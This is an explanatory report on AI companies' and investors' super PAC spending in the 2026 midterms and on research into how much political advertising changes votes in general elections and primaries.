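# Forecasting whether AI industry election spending will succeed or provoke a backlash

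## Who is spending, what they want, and how the money may be spent

AI companies, their executives and their investors paid for ads supporting or opposing dozens of candidates before the midterms of November 3, 2026, when voters elect the whole House of Representatives and about a third of the Senate. They hoped to shape the AI laws that Congress and the state legislatures will write. They disagreed about what those laws should be, so most of the money went to two rival networks that sometimes spent against each other.

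Technology money had reached politics before, mostly as donations from individual executives and corporate committees. Katie Harbath, who worked on public policy at Facebook for a decade, called the new approach "a real experiment" in WYSU's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026), an NPR report. Super PACs devoted to AI spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to a tracker run by the writer Molly White and cited in Stan (2026), *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. That is less than 1 percent of the more than $11 billion spent on political advertising by late October, a total reported in Koltai (2026), *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, a Bellingcat investigation. But more than a quarter of the AI money went into a single Democratic primary in New York.

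### The legal forms

The rules that allow spending on this scale date from 2010, when the Supreme Court decided *Citizens United v. FEC*. The Court held that the government may not cap what corporations spend on elections, provided they spend independently of the candidates. (The FEC is the Federal Election Commission, the agency that collects and publishes reports on campaign money.)

A super PAC is a political committee that may accept contributions of any size from people, companies and unions and spend unlimited amounts on elections, but it may not give money to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. An ordinary PAC may give to candidates within limits. The ordinary PACs of Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic gave campaigns a combined $2.4 million this cycle, about 4 percent of what the two big AI super PAC networks spent, according to *AI & data centers* on PaidForPolitics,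 a site that compiles FEC filings.

Super PACs spend most of their money on independent expenditures: ads, mailers and texts that urge people to vote for or against a named candidate and are made without any campaign's involvement. Whoever signs the report on this spending certifies its independence under penalty of perjury. The standard wording, which appears in America PAC's *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026), rules out anything done at a candidate's "request or suggestion".

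Voters learn about the spending much sooner than they learn about the donors. According to PaidForPolitics' *Late money*, a group must report its independent expenditures within 48 hours once they reach $10,000, or within 24 hours once they reach $1,000 in the final 20 days of a campaign. These reports list the candidate, the amount and the firm that was paid. Donors' names come in the regular reports, which committees file quarterly or monthly, with extra ones due around an election. For example, MAGA Inc., a super PAC unconnected to the AI networks, filed its *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) for October 15 to November 23 on December 3. Someone who gave on October 15 could pay for nearly three weeks of advertising before the vote and stay unnamed until a month after it.

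A group can also avoid revealing its donors before a primary by forming or raising its money late. *Outside Groups Hide Their Sources of Funding* (Goddard, 2026) cites a Politico count that by mid-June super PACs had spent more than $48 million on House and Senate primaries without having to reveal their donors before the vote. That was more than double the figure at the same point in the 2024 cycle.

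Dark-money groups do not have to name their donors. Most are 501(c)(4) organisations, a tax category for "social welfare" nonprofits. NOTUS (2026) reports that such a group can run ads that praise or attack a politician by name, and if the ads avoid phrases such as "vote for", "elect" or "defeat", it only has to tell the tax authorities once a year how much it raised in total. The main constraint is that electing candidates may not be the group's primary activity, which lawyers have usually read as a limit of just under half its spending.

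A nonprofit may also give to a super PAC, which then reports the nonprofit as its donor but not the people who funded the nonprofit.

### The networks and their money

Leading the Future launched in August 2025 on the model of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC network. It favours light regulation and has a nonprofit advocacy arm, Build American AI. The parent committee reported no independent expenditures of its own, but passes money to Think Big, which backs Democrats, and American Mission, which backs Republicans. This lets the same donors appeal to opposite audiences. Koltai found a Think Big ad that recommended the Utah Democrat Ben McAdams because he had "fought back against MAGA", and an American Mission ad that called the Texas Republican Chris Gober a "MAGA warrior".

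Four people gave nearly all the money that filings had linked to the parent committee by the summer. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each. Greg Brockman, president of OpenAI, and his wife Anna gave $12.5 million each. Andreessen Horowitz is an investor in OpenAI.

It is hard to say how much the network raised in total. Its leaders claimed to have raised $125 million in the second half of 2025 alone and more than $140 million by April 2026, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). In July, NPR put the sum at "more than $75 million". Koltai gives $125 million and attributes it to FEC filings, but that is hard to reconcile with other figures from the same filings. The parent committee had spent about $52 million by the eve of the election. The whole network held $34 million in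 cash in October, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises an analysis by The Intercept. Together those come to $86 million. The most likely explanation is that the larger totals include the nonprofit arm, which doesn't report its income to the FEC, and perhaps pledges that never arrived. Brockman, for example, withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million, according to Curi's *AI safety money floods into political races* (2026).

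Public First appeared a few months later as a deliberate counterweight. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, is one of its founders, and it wants stronger AI safeguards. Here the centre of the network is a nonprofit, Public First Action, which feeds three super PACs: Jobs and Democracy for Democrats, Defending Our Values for Republicans, and the bipartisan Public First PAC. By Koltai's reading of the filings the nonprofit had given them $24.3 million, which is roughly nine-tenths of what the three went on to spend on candidates. So the public can name the people behind most of Leading the Future's campaign money and cannot name the people behind most of Public First's. (Leading the Future is less open about where its money goes: it routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies.)

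Public First Action's only large publicly known donor is Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and is OpenAI's closest rival. It gave $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. The money is for public education and policy work, and Public First Action cannot use it to influence the election of any candidate for federal, state or local office. For some weeks after the first gift, the press assumed it would pay for campaign ads. Transformer reported the restriction that spring in *Anthropic's donations can't be used to influence elections*, after asking the company whether the gift complied with the ban on political contributions by government contractors. Anthropic (2026) has since put the restriction in writing for both gifts. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, separately gave $1 million of his own money to the network's super PAC side, where no such limit applies.

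The distinction between political activity and other advocacy is unclear in practice. Transformer describes a Public First Action campaign that said "New Jersey needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer" and told people to call him and urge him to stand firm on AI safeguards. Because the ad didn't tell anyone how to vote, it doesn't necessarily count as political activity under the tax rules, and restricted money might fund ads like it.

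Restricted gifts can also increase election spending indirectly. If a nonprofit has to keep election work under half of its spending, each restricted dollar it spends on education lets it spend almost another dollar, from other donors, on elections. Forty million dollars of education spending would allow nearly $40 million of election spending, more than the $24.3 million that Public First Action passed to its super PACs. This is an upper bound, because Transformer cautions that the group may have to stay well below half. Anthropic's gifts are therefore relevant to the campaign, even though they aren't campaign money.

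Two other efforts are harder to measure. Meta, the owner of Facebook, funds super PACs focused on AI policy in Texas and California, and joins Google in backing another focused on California's legislature. These committees report to state authorities, so national totals exclude them. On the Republican side, Taylor Budowich, formerly Donald Trump's deputy chief of staff, leads a dark-money group that announced a plan to spend $100 million. That figure is only an intention, and because the group is a 501(c)(4), it could not have spent most of the money on campaigns anyway.

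| Network | Main known donors | Raised | Spent for or against federal candidates, to November 11, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, Greg and Anna Brockman | About $75–86 million visible in filings; over $140 million by its own count | $36.0 million |
| Public First | Anthropic ($40 million, barred from elections), Dario Amodei ($1 million), others unnamed | Over $100 million by its own count, with Anthropic's July gift | $26.8 million |
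| Meta's state committees | Meta, with Google in one California group | Reported to the states | Outside the federal totals |
| Budowich's group | Unnamed | Undisclosed | Announced a $100 million plan, not limited to campaigns |

The spending figures come from PaidForPolitics. Public First's total comes from Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026), published three weeks before Anthropic's second gift. The two networks spent $62.8 million of the $79 million, and smaller players spent the remaining $16 million or so. One was You Can Push Back, a super PAC set up by the crypto investor Chris Larsen, which spent $3.3 million in the New York primary. Guardrails Alliance, a group backed by tech workers who want regulation, raised $11.7 million through its super PAC and its nonprofit.

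On campaign spending, then, the two sides were closer than the early headlines suggested. Leading the Future outspent its rival by about a third.

### One national rulebook or stronger safeguards

The dispute is mainly about federal preemption, Congress's constitutional power to override conflicting state laws or bar states from legislating on a subject at all. This matters for AI because several states have acted while Congress has not. New York's RAISE Act, for example, requires AI companies to report safety incidents and publish information about their safeguards. A federal law with a broad enough preemption clause would end those requirements.

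The effect of preemption depends on what Congress puts in place of state rules. Congress could set a national minimum and let states add to it, set a national standard and forbid anything stricter, or remove state laws without replacing them. Safety advocates fear the last option most.

Leading the Future says it supports candidates committed to a "national regulatory framework for AI". NOTUS calls that phrase an industry euphemism for blocking states from enforcing their own AI laws. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) reports the industry's argument that fifty separate sets of state rules would slow development and give China an advantage. The argument has some merit, because a company that releases one model to the whole country has to satisfy the strictest state, which in effect lets that state's legislature set national policy.

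Public First doesn't reject a national law either. According to Axios' *Anthropic pours $20 million into AI policy fight* (2026), it says Congress should not override the states without a strong federal standard. It also wants export controls on advanced chips and more public insight into AI companies. Anthropic's own proposals go further and include mandatory testing of models that pose catastrophic risks, independent evaluation, civil penalties, and a way for government to slow or block a dangerous release. Both camps can therefore say they favour federal rules, and a candidate can repeat either slogan without committing to much. The test of a bill that removes state laws is whether it puts comparable duties in their place.

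Congress rejected limits on state AI laws twice in 2025, with members of both parties opposed. Most legislation needs 60 of the Senate's 100 votes, more than either party normally holds, which is why both networks run an arm for each party. State laws stand unless Congress acts, so Leading the Future needs Congress to pass legislation, while Public First can protect those laws just by keeping its opponents short of 60 votes. Public First still needs Congress to act for its larger aims.

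### What success and backlash mean here

Wins are the easiest kind of success to count, but also the easiest to inflate, because a super PAC can buy ads for candidates who would have won by thirty points anyway. The more important measure is how many races turned out as the donors wanted because of the spending.

A network can also succeed by winning the votes of lawmakers, including those it never spent money on. Molly White, who runs the tracker, argues in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026) that much of these groups' leverage in Congress comes from members' fear of them. She had told NPR in the summer that one junior member of Congress would hardly change AI policy, and that the real audience was every other candidate thinking of taking a position. On this view, a network might lose every race it spends on and still succeed if enough lawmakers decide that AI regulation isn't worth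 the trouble.

The groups' success also depends on what becomes law. Leading the Future wants a federal statute that preempts state AI laws on terms the industry likes. Public First wants binding federal safeguards or, failing that, the survival of the state ones. A group can win a race without getting closer to the law it wants. In the New York primary, Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against Alex Bores, a sponsor of the RAISE Act, and he lost to Micah Lasher, who had co-sponsored the same act.

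Here, "backlash" means a loss that the spending itself causes for its own side, which is narrower than the meaning in most news coverage. Many Americans would dislike data centres and worry about their jobs even if no AI company had ever bought a campaign ad, so a candidate who loses because voters dislike AI has not suffered a backlash against the spending. In a backlash, the favoured candidate may lose votes once people learn who paid. The campaign may make AI a higher priority for voters, so that more of them demand the regulation the donors wanted to avoid. Or donors and lawmakers may pull away because the association has become embarrassing. Brockman's withdrawn $25 million may be an early example of the last kind, since Curi attributes his decision partly to a revolt inside OpenAI.

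## How many votes advertising moves in a general election

The AI super PACs spent mostly on advertising, so their direct effect on the general election depends on how many votes ads move. Political scientists know more about this for television than for any other medium. Ads move some votes, but rarely enough to change the winner unless the race is close and one side advertises much more than the other.

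Campaigns and super PACs buy time from local television stations, and each broadcast of an ad is one airing. Stations sell time by media market, a group of counties that receive the same local channels, and the country has 210 of these markets. Prices rise with audience size and with demand for air time as election day approaches. Federal law entitles candidates to a station's lowest rates in the last 60 days before a general election, but outside groups have no such right, so a super PAC usually gets fewer airings than a candidate for the same money.

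### From airings to vote share

The fullest evidence on the effect of those airings comes from Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw (2022), in *The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections*. They assembled county-level results and advertising records for more than 4,500 races between 2000 and 2018, including five presidential elections, 331 Senate races, 226 races for governor, 3,859 House races and 237 for other state offices. For each county, they subtracted the number of Republican ads aired on broadcast television in the last 64 days of the campaign from the number of Democratic ads. They counted ads from parties and outside groups as well as from candidates, so the estimates cover super PAC advertising.

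A simple comparison of heavily and lightly advertised counties would mislead, because campaigns choose where to advertise. If a party buys most of its ads where it already expects to do well, the ads will look far more effective than they are. When only the year is held constant, 100 extra Democratic airings in a presidential race are associated with a Democratic vote share 0.158 points higher.

Sides and colleagues dealt with this problem in two ways. The first, a difference-in-differences design, compares each county with itself over time and with the rest of its state in the same year. Suppose a Senate candidate advertises more than her opponent in one media market and the same amount in another, and that the two parties had advertised equally in both markets at the previous election. If her party's vote improves by 0.4 points in the first market and by 0.2 in the second, the method attributes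 the 0.2-point difference to the extra advertising. This removes the effects of each county's lasting partisan lean and of anything that helps or hurts a candidate across the whole state, such as a scandal or a good year for her party. For House races, the comparison is within a single district.

A campaign might still have bought ads in an area because its private polls showed the area moving its way. The second design therefore compares neighbouring counties in the same state on opposite sides of a media market boundary. Indiana County and Cambria County in Pennsylvania are both largely rural, and both gave Mitt Romney about 58 percent of the vote in 2012, but Indiana County is in the Pittsburgh market and Cambria County is in the Johnstown and Altoona market. Spenkuch and Toniatti (2018), in *Political Advertising and Election Results*, used the same method on the presidential elections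 of 2004 to 2012. They point out that campaigns buy ads for whole markets, while a set of border counties typically holds only about 5 percent of the population of its markets. A campaign is unlikely to have had those counties in mind, so the difference in advertising between neighbours is close to random.

The border design tests cause and effect more convincingly, but it leaves out most big cities, so Sides and colleagues report both. They also checked whether advertising in a later election predicted the result of an earlier one, which would have revealed a hidden trend that their methods had missed, and found that it did not. With these controls, the presidential estimate falls from 0.158 points to 0.027 in the first design and 0.018 in the second, so more than four-fifths of the apparent effect came from where campaigns chose to advertise.

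The table gives the gain in a candidate's share of the two-party vote, in percentage points, from airing 100 more ads than the opponent. The last column gives the advertising cost per vote gained.

| Office | Border counties | All counties | Cost per vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| President | 0.018 | 0.027 | $365 |
| Senate | 0.038 | 0.055 | $200 |
| Governor | 0.055 | 0.087 | $125 |
| House | 0.084 | 0.091 | No estimate |
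| Attorney general | 0.192 | 0.260 | No estimate |
| State treasurer | 0.352 | 0.337 | No estimate |

Ads do more where voters know less. In surveys between 2006 and 2018, 47 percent of respondents could not place House candidates on a scale from liberal to conservative, against 15 percent for presidential candidates, and advertising reduced that ignorance far more in House races than in presidential ones. A voter who has never heard of a candidate can learn something from a 30-second ad. (For the same reason, ads have more room to work in primaries, where voters also lack a party label to go by.)

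Researchers disagree about how much of the effect is persuasion rather than turnout. Spenkuch and Toniatti concluded that presidential ads worked largely by changing which party's supporters turned out. Sides and colleagues found little support for that idea outside their weaker design. Among border counties, a Democratic lead in ads had no measurable effect on the gap between Democratic and Republican turnout. Ads for one office also didn't help the same party's candidates for other offices, which they should have done if they were bringing partisans to the polls. Ads have much larger effects in down-ballot races, which also fits persuasion better, because a partisan who turns out tends to vote for the whole ticket.

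The data end in 2018, but the effects were no smaller in the later elections studied and did not differ clearly between midterm and presidential years, which makes the estimates more useful for 2026. The count leaves out local cable and online ads, a larger omission now than it was then.

### A worked House race

The estimates give a simple rule for any race:

change in vote share = effect per 100 airings × (own airings − opponent's airings) / 100

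If a House candidate and her allies air 1,000 more ads than the other side in September and October, the rule gives her a gain of 0.84 points with the border-county estimate (0.084 × 10) and 0.91 points with the other (0.091 × 10). In a district where 300,000 people vote, that is about 2,500 to 2,700 votes. If those voters would all otherwise have chosen her opponent, the margin moves by twice as much, about 1.7 to 1.8 points. That would be enough to win a race she was going to lose by one point, but not one she was going to lose by five.

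The border-county estimate for the House has a standard error of 0.022, so the gain from a 1,000-airing lead could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4 to 1.3 points. A lead that large is uncommon. The average county in the study saw about 450 Democratic and 375 Republican House ads over the whole period.

If her opponent responds by adding 600 airings, her lead shrinks to 400 and her gain to about 0.35 points. If he adds 1,000, her lead and the predicted effect both fall to zero, however much the two sides have spent. Sides and colleagues found that the two parties' advertising was nearly even on average in most kinds of race, and that where one side advertised very heavily, the other typically did too.

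The value of an extra ad purchase depends on how much of it the other side matches. If opponents answer three of every four added ads, buying 1,000 airings in a House race yields a lead of 250 and a gain of a little over 0.2 points. Matching is a particular problem for the AI networks, because an ad campaign by Leading the Future in a close race gives both Public First and the opposing party a reason to buy ads on the other side. The candidate's allies may also move their money elsewhere once they see a super PAC covering the race, which would shrink the lead further.

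Advertising can still make sense for the people who buy it. A candidate who stopped while her opponent kept going would lose the 0.84 points in the example. Sides and colleagues found that vote share rose almost in a straight line with the size of the advertising lead, flattening only at very high volumes.

The cost per vote is the price of a block of airings divided by the votes it should gain. At $200 per vote, a $2 million advantage in a Senate race gains about 10,000 votes, enough to have reversed several recent results. The AI super PACs spent the most in the general election on a Senate race in South Carolina, and their side lost. These figures use 2016 prices and could easily be off by a factor of two, since Spenkuch and Toniatti's estimate for presidential races, about $170 per vote, is less than half the later one. In House races the cost must vary widely by place. A broadcast in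 the New York market, for example, reaches more than a dozen districts, so most people who see a candidate's ad cannot vote for her.

Outside the New York primary, the AI super PACs spent less than $900,000 per seat on average. At the Senate rate, that would have gained around 4,400 votes per race if all of it had bought unanswered broadcast ads in the last two months. The actual average gain in the general election must be lower, because some of the money went to other primaries, mailers and online ads, and opponents could reply.

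### What field experiments found

The county studies infer the effect of ads from where they ran. Field experiments test it directly by contacting some randomly chosen voters and not others. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) combined 40 such experiments on mail, phone calls, canvassing, television and online ads with nine new ones, which tested door-to-door conversations by Working America, an organisation affiliated with the country's main trade union federation.

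Their best estimate of the effect of campaign contact in the last two months of a general election was essentially zero. In the earlier studies, the average gain was 0.13 percentage points, or about one voter persuaded for every 800 contacted. The range of uncertainty ran from −0.29 to 0.55 points, and the top of that range is about one voter in 180. The new experiments, which measured the effect of canvassing much more precisely, also found no average effect.

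For television, this only slightly contradicts the county studies, because only two of the experiments close to an election involved television. One found a gain of 1.2 points, with a range from −2.3 to 4.7, and the other a loss of 0.4, with a range from −2.2 to 1.4. Both ranges include zero and the 0.8 or 0.9 points that a 1,000-airing lead should produce in a House race. Kalla and Broockman's result is strong evidence that a single mailer or visit does very little in October, but weak evidence about a sustained television campaign. They acknowledged this in a plain-language summary, *What Election Campaigns Need to Learn to Persuade Voters*, writing that researchers know least about TV.

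They explain the null result by the party label and by how much voters already know. By October, most voters have heard what they care to know, and fewer and fewer hold views that pull them away from their own party, so another reminder of what a candidate stands for can change little. Matching ads from an opponent cannot explain the null result, because the experiments randomised individual voters or small areas, and an opponent could not have advertised only to the people in the treatment group.

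Contacting voters did change votes in unusual conditions. Before the 2008 Senate election in Oregon, an abortion-rights group surveyed voters, identified those who shared its view, and wrote to tell them that the incumbent opposed abortion. The letters moved their votes by an estimated 3.9 points. The method depended on the senator having supporters who disagreed with him on an issue they cared about without knowing it, and on a group willing to find them individually. An AI super PAC could copy it only where voters care enough about AI policy to abandon a candidate over it.

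Persuasion also faded quickly in the experiments. Contact made more than two months before the election moved vote choice by an average of 2.1 points when measured immediately, though with wide uncertainty. When researchers surveyed voters again later, the effect was −0.6 points, not distinguishable from zero. The clearest case is a Texas experiment by Alan Gerber and colleagues, which Spenkuch and Toniatti describe. Eleven months before the 2006 election for governor, Gerber's team randomised when an ad campaign would start in 18 media markets and polled voters as it ran. Support rose by about five points, but nearly all of the gain disappeared within one to two weeks.

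Campaigns don't act as if every ad fades that fast. More than 80 percent of television impressions in general elections come two weeks or more before the vote, according to *How Campaign Ads Stimulate Political Interest*. The paper suggests this may be because ads lead people to follow more political news, so they hear the campaign's message again from other sources. Sides and colleagues found that summer ads had no effect on results, while September ads counted about as much as October ads. The Texas campaign ran long before most voters were paying attention and faced little opposing advertising, so its rate of decay may be a poor guide to September. Either way, money a super PAC spends on general-election ads before Labor Day is mostly wasted, unless it achieves something else, such as frightening off an opponent.

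### Why ads look stronger in surveys

Campaigns and academics also test ads in online surveys, where they can show each ad to some respondents at random and measure the result within minutes. Throughout the 2016 presidential campaign, Coppock, Hill and Vavreck tested 49 real ads this way in 59 experiments on 34,000 people, with a car insurance commercial as the comparison (*The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, 2020). The average ad moved vote choice by 0.7 points in its sponsor's favour, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Effects were similar for attack and promotional ads, for Democrats and Republicans, and for viewers inside and outside battleground states. Ads from outside groups did somewhat worse on vote choice than candidates' own, but the gap was within the margin of error.

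Their results also show how a few striking numbers can mislead. Had journals published only the statistically significant weeks, readers would have seen one large positive effect in October and three negative ones, and might have built a theory on them. (The biggest weekly gain in a candidate's rating was 0.43 on a five-point scale, slightly less than the article said, according to the published *Errata on Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020)*. None of the corrections alters its conclusions.)

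*How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) uses a larger archive, with 146 experiments on 617 ads and about 500,000 respondents. It includes every relevant test that the company Swayable ran for Democratic and left-leaning groups in 2018 and 2020, so campaigns could not hide the failures. The average ad moved vote choice by 2.3 points in the 2018 races, by 1.2 points in the 2020 races below the presidential level, and by 0.8 points in the 2020 presidential race.

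These effects, each from a single viewing, are far larger than those in real elections. Sides and colleagues estimated that one airing in the 2012 presidential race reached 3 to 4 percent of the audience, so a lead of 1,000 airings means the average person sees 30 to 40 more ads for one side. If House ads reach similar audiences, each extra viewing adds 0.02 to 0.03 points. Hewitt and colleagues also compared the two settings and concluded that an ad's effect in a survey is roughly 100 times its effect in the field. The *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* leaves that ratio unchanged.

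Part of the gap comes from attention. Survey respondents have agreed to watch the ad, while viewers at home can look at their phones or leave the room. Respondents also answer questions about voting right after watching, before the effect can fade, while the election may be weeks away. The survey compares one side's message with an unrelated commercial or a public service announcement, but in a real campaign viewers may see the other side's reply in the same break. Some respondents may also guess what the researchers want to hear and answer accordingly. A super PAC that tells its donors an ad "moved voters three points in testing" may be reporting the survey result accurately, but that result doesn't measure the ad's effect in an election.

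### Why testing favours rich campaigns

Survey tests are still useful for choosing among ads. In Hewitt and colleagues' data, the standard deviation of the ads' true effects was about half the average effect. It was 1.4 points in 2018 (the errata correct the article's 1.5), 0.5 in the lower races of 2020 and 0.3 in the presidential race. So it is common for an ad to be 50 percent better than the average, but nobody could reliably predict which one. The researchers coded the ads for tone, messenger, emotion, use of facts and many other features that consultants and academics consider important, and almost nothing that predicted success in one election did so in the next.

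To find its best ad, a campaign therefore has to make several and test them, and testing gains more votes when the campaign spends more on airing the winner. Hewitt and colleagues simulated a typical Senate campaign, assuming that each vote costs $200 without testing, each ad costs $15,000 to produce and each survey respondent costs $2.50. They found that campaigns should spend 10 to 13 percent of their media budgets on testing. A campaign with $1 million would gain about 1,600 extra votes, while one with $5 million would gain about 15,200, almost ten times as many for five times the money. The cost per vote would fall to about $150 and $125, respectively.

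There are reasons to discount this a little. The simulation assumes that the best ad in a survey would beat the others by the same proportion on television, which no one has tested properly. Four of the eight researchers have a financial interest in Swayable, and opponents can test their ads too. The argument is still broadly sound, but it applies less strongly to the AI networks than their total budgets suggest. An ad that works in one race may fail in the next, so the budget for each race is what matters, and the AI super PACs' average was nearer to $1 million than to $5 million.

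### Social media, streaming and AI-made ads

In the newest large experiment, *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2026) worked with Meta to remove political ads from some users' feeds for the six weeks before the 2020 election. The study had 36,906 participants on Facebook and 25,925 on Instagram. Facebook users who kept their political ads saw 132 on average. Removing the ads had no detectable effect on what people knew, how they felt about Donald Trump, whether they voted or how much they gave to campaigns.

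Allcott and colleagues could have missed an effect as large as that of television ads. They scored a vote for Trump as +1 and a vote for Joe Biden as −1, and they can rule out only changes larger than about 0.027 on that scale, or 2.7 points in the margin between the candidates. Television's effect in presidential races is far smaller. Spenkuch and Toniatti found that an average of 22 more ads seen per person shifted the margin by half a point. Also, only 26 percent of the presidential ads on Facebook tried to persuade, while 46 percent asked for donations, and Democrats mainly saw Democratic ads while Republicans mainly saw Republican ones.

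The same team's research brief for the Cato Institute uses these results to estimate that an extra $1,000 of social media ads gained at most 30 net votes, compared with about 6 for television. Social media ads could therefore be anywhere from worthless to five times as efficient as TV ads. A smaller experiment points towards the low end of that range. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) randomised ads on Facebook and Instagram in Florida during the 2018 midterms and compared actual vote shares by precinct. The ads received more than 1.1 million impressions, and their estimated effect was very small and fairly precise.

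Averages may hide effects on particular groups. *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout* (2026) presents evidence that ads designed to keep chosen groups from voting probably succeeded with some of them. This is a reason to be cautious about claiming that online ads do nothing, but the evidence concerns turnout among narrow targets, so it can't be used to estimate how many voters a group could win over for a friendly candidate.

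Political advertising is growing fastest on streaming. In March the trade publication The Current reported that the research firm AdImpact projected about $2.5 billion of political ads on internet-connected televisions this cycle. S&P Global (2026) expected broadcast and cable television to keep close to half of all political ad money. No one appears to have published an estimate of votes per dollar for streaming comparable to those for broadcast. Streaming's main advantage should be in House races, because a campaign can show a streaming ad only to households in the district, while on broadcast it pays to reach the whole market. If a third of a market's viewers live in the district, two-thirds of the broadcast money is wasted, so streaming is the better buy as long as each view costs less than three times as much. That would lower the cost per vote without making the ad more persuasive.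 Earlier gains from targeting were modest. Barack Obama's 2012 campaign estimated that better data had made its television buying about 14 percent more efficient than in 2008.

Production costs and long lead times have kept campaigns from making many versions of a television ad, according to Campaigns & Elections' *The 2026 Midterms Are Where AI Meets the TV Ad*. AI tools cut both, so campaigns can test more versions and air the most persuasive one. If ads vary as much as Hewitt and colleagues found, and if tests were perfect, the best of five ads would be about 60 percent more persuasive than the average, and the best of 20 about 95 percent more. At $15,000 each, the extra 15 ads would once have cost $225,000, and AI could remove most of that cost.

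The tests would still cost money. In surveys, the effects of ads in races below the presidential level differ by around half a point, so telling them apart takes thousands of respondents per ad. Testing 20 ads on 5,000 people each would cost $250,000 at the price used in the simulation, more than a quarter of what the AI super PACs spent on an average race. Even if ads had twice the effect, a 1,000-airing lead in a House race would be worth less than two points of vote share, and the opponent can buy the same tools.

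## Primaries and state races, where voters know the candidates least

Party labels limit the effect of most general-election ads, but the candidates in a primary all belong to the same party. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, an analysis of FEC records for The Intercept, Sledge (2026) counted $50.7 million of primary spending by the AI networks Leading the Future and Public First, about four-fifths of what they spent on federal candidates.

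Money might also have more effect in primaries because fewer people vote in them. Moving 1,000 voters from one candidate to her main rival shifts the margin by 0.7 points in a general election with 300,000 voters, but by 1.9 points with about 108,000 voters, the turnout in the New York primary that drew so much AI money. And in a district that one party always wins, the primary decides who goes to Congress.

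### Television in presidential primaries

Bird and Peress (2025), in *Estimating the persuasive effects of advertising in presidential primary elections*, studied the contests from 2000 to 2016. To get around the usual problem that candidates choose where to advertise, they used the fact that states vote on different dates. Candidates buy the great majority of their ads in the last two weeks before a state votes, but media markets cross state lines. In late February 2016, people in the Maryland suburbs of Washington could see ads aimed at Virginia, which voted on March 1, although Maryland didn't vote until April 26. Campaigns weren't targeting those Marylanders, so the number of ads they saw shouldn't depend on how well a candidate was doing in Maryland.

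Bird and Peress looked for people in this position among more than 800,000 respondents to daily national surveys, and related their preferences to the ads that had run in their media market over the previous four weeks. They measured advertising in gross rating points, where 1,000 points means that the average person saw an ad ten times. Most candidates bought less than that. In an evenly matched two-candidate race, 1,000 points of positive ads raised the advertiser's vote share by 1.7 to 3.0 percentage points, and the same amount of attack ads raised it by 0.4 to 4.1. The ranges come from three versions of the analysis, limited to respondents whose own primary was at least two, four or eight weeks away.

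These effects are much larger than the presidential estimates of Sides and colleagues, whose rate implies less than a tenth of a point for the same exposure. But Sides and colleagues counted actual votes, while Bird and Peress used polls taken weeks before people could vote, and much of the early effect may have faded by election day. The general-election study closest in method to Bird and Peress's found 4.2 to 5.8 points per 1,000 rating points. By that comparison, ads had somewhat less effect in primaries, so removing the party label did not by itself make television ads more effective.

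But presidential candidates are unusually famous, and Sides and colleagues found ads far more effective in races for obscure offices such as state treasurer, even though those candidates had party labels. Together, the two studies suggest that voters' ignorance of the candidates matters more than the missing label, though in a House primary voters usually don't know the candidates and have no party label to tell them apart.

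Bird and Peress also found that an attack can help its target when several candidates are running. In their model every candidate has a score, u, and the scores determine the vote shares:

share of candidate j = e^(u_j) / (e^(u_1) + e^(u_2) + … + e^(u_J))

Positive ads raise the advertiser's score. Attack ads raise the attacker's score and, by a smaller amount, the target's. The target loses votes only if the attacker is already popular enough, with more than 35 percent of the vote not going to the target in the two-week version of the analysis, or more than 48 percent in the four-week version. In a two-person race the attacker holds all of that vote, so attacks do reduce the target's support. For example, 1,000 points of attack ads by Al Gore in 2000 would have lowered Bill Bradley's vote share by 2.5 points. In the crowded Republican field of 2012, every candidate in the model gains from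 attacks, and the weakest gain most.

The likely reason is that voters take an attack as a sign that the target is a serious contender. In surveys from 2000 and 2004, respondents in places with more ads attacking a long-shot candidate gave that candidate better odds of winning.

Much of the benefit of an attack goes to the candidate who makes it, and a super PAC isn't on the ballot to receive it. Taken literally, the model implies that a group that attacks one candidate and promotes nobody will help the candidate it attacks. The estimate comes from presidential races, so applying it to a House primary is a stretch, but it is a reason to doubt that attack spending works the same way in a crowded primary as in a two-way race.

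### Field experiments in primaries and state races

Experiments with mail, phone calls and visits are more encouraging for spenders. Kalla and Broockman found an average effect of zero close to a general election but clearly positive effects in primaries and ballot measure campaigns. Nearly all of those primaries and ballot measure campaigns were competitive, so competition alone can't explain why persuasion fails in general elections. Their canvassing partner, Working America, also had larger effects than usual in a 2015 primary. In a summary for practitioners, Kalla and Broockman suggest that advocacy groups may get more for their money by shifting it to primaries and ballot measures.

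The individual experiments are much less precise than that advice might suggest. In one primary for an open county commission seat, volunteers' phone calls raised support for their candidate by an estimated 18.6 points (standard error 8), and visits from the candidate herself raised it by 42.3 points (standard error 19). The true effects could be much smaller. In Pennsylvania's 2002 Democratic primary for governor, on which the two sides spent nearly $30 million, the estimated gain from mail and phone calls was 2 or 3 points, less than the standard error of 3.8.

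Candidates for state legislatures are often just as obscure, but in a general election they have party labels. Kalla and Broockman list several experiments in these races in their appendix. In three North Carolina legislative races in 2014, the cooperating candidates won 45.6 percent of the voters who got their mail and 45.6 percent of those who didn't. In three state Senate races elsewhere, an August mailing raised support by 3.0 points within days, but two months later the effect was −0.7 points, indistinguishable from zero. Facebook ads for a state House candidate also had no measurable effect. Most of these estimates are uncertain by several points either way, so an effect large enough to decide a close race is still possible.

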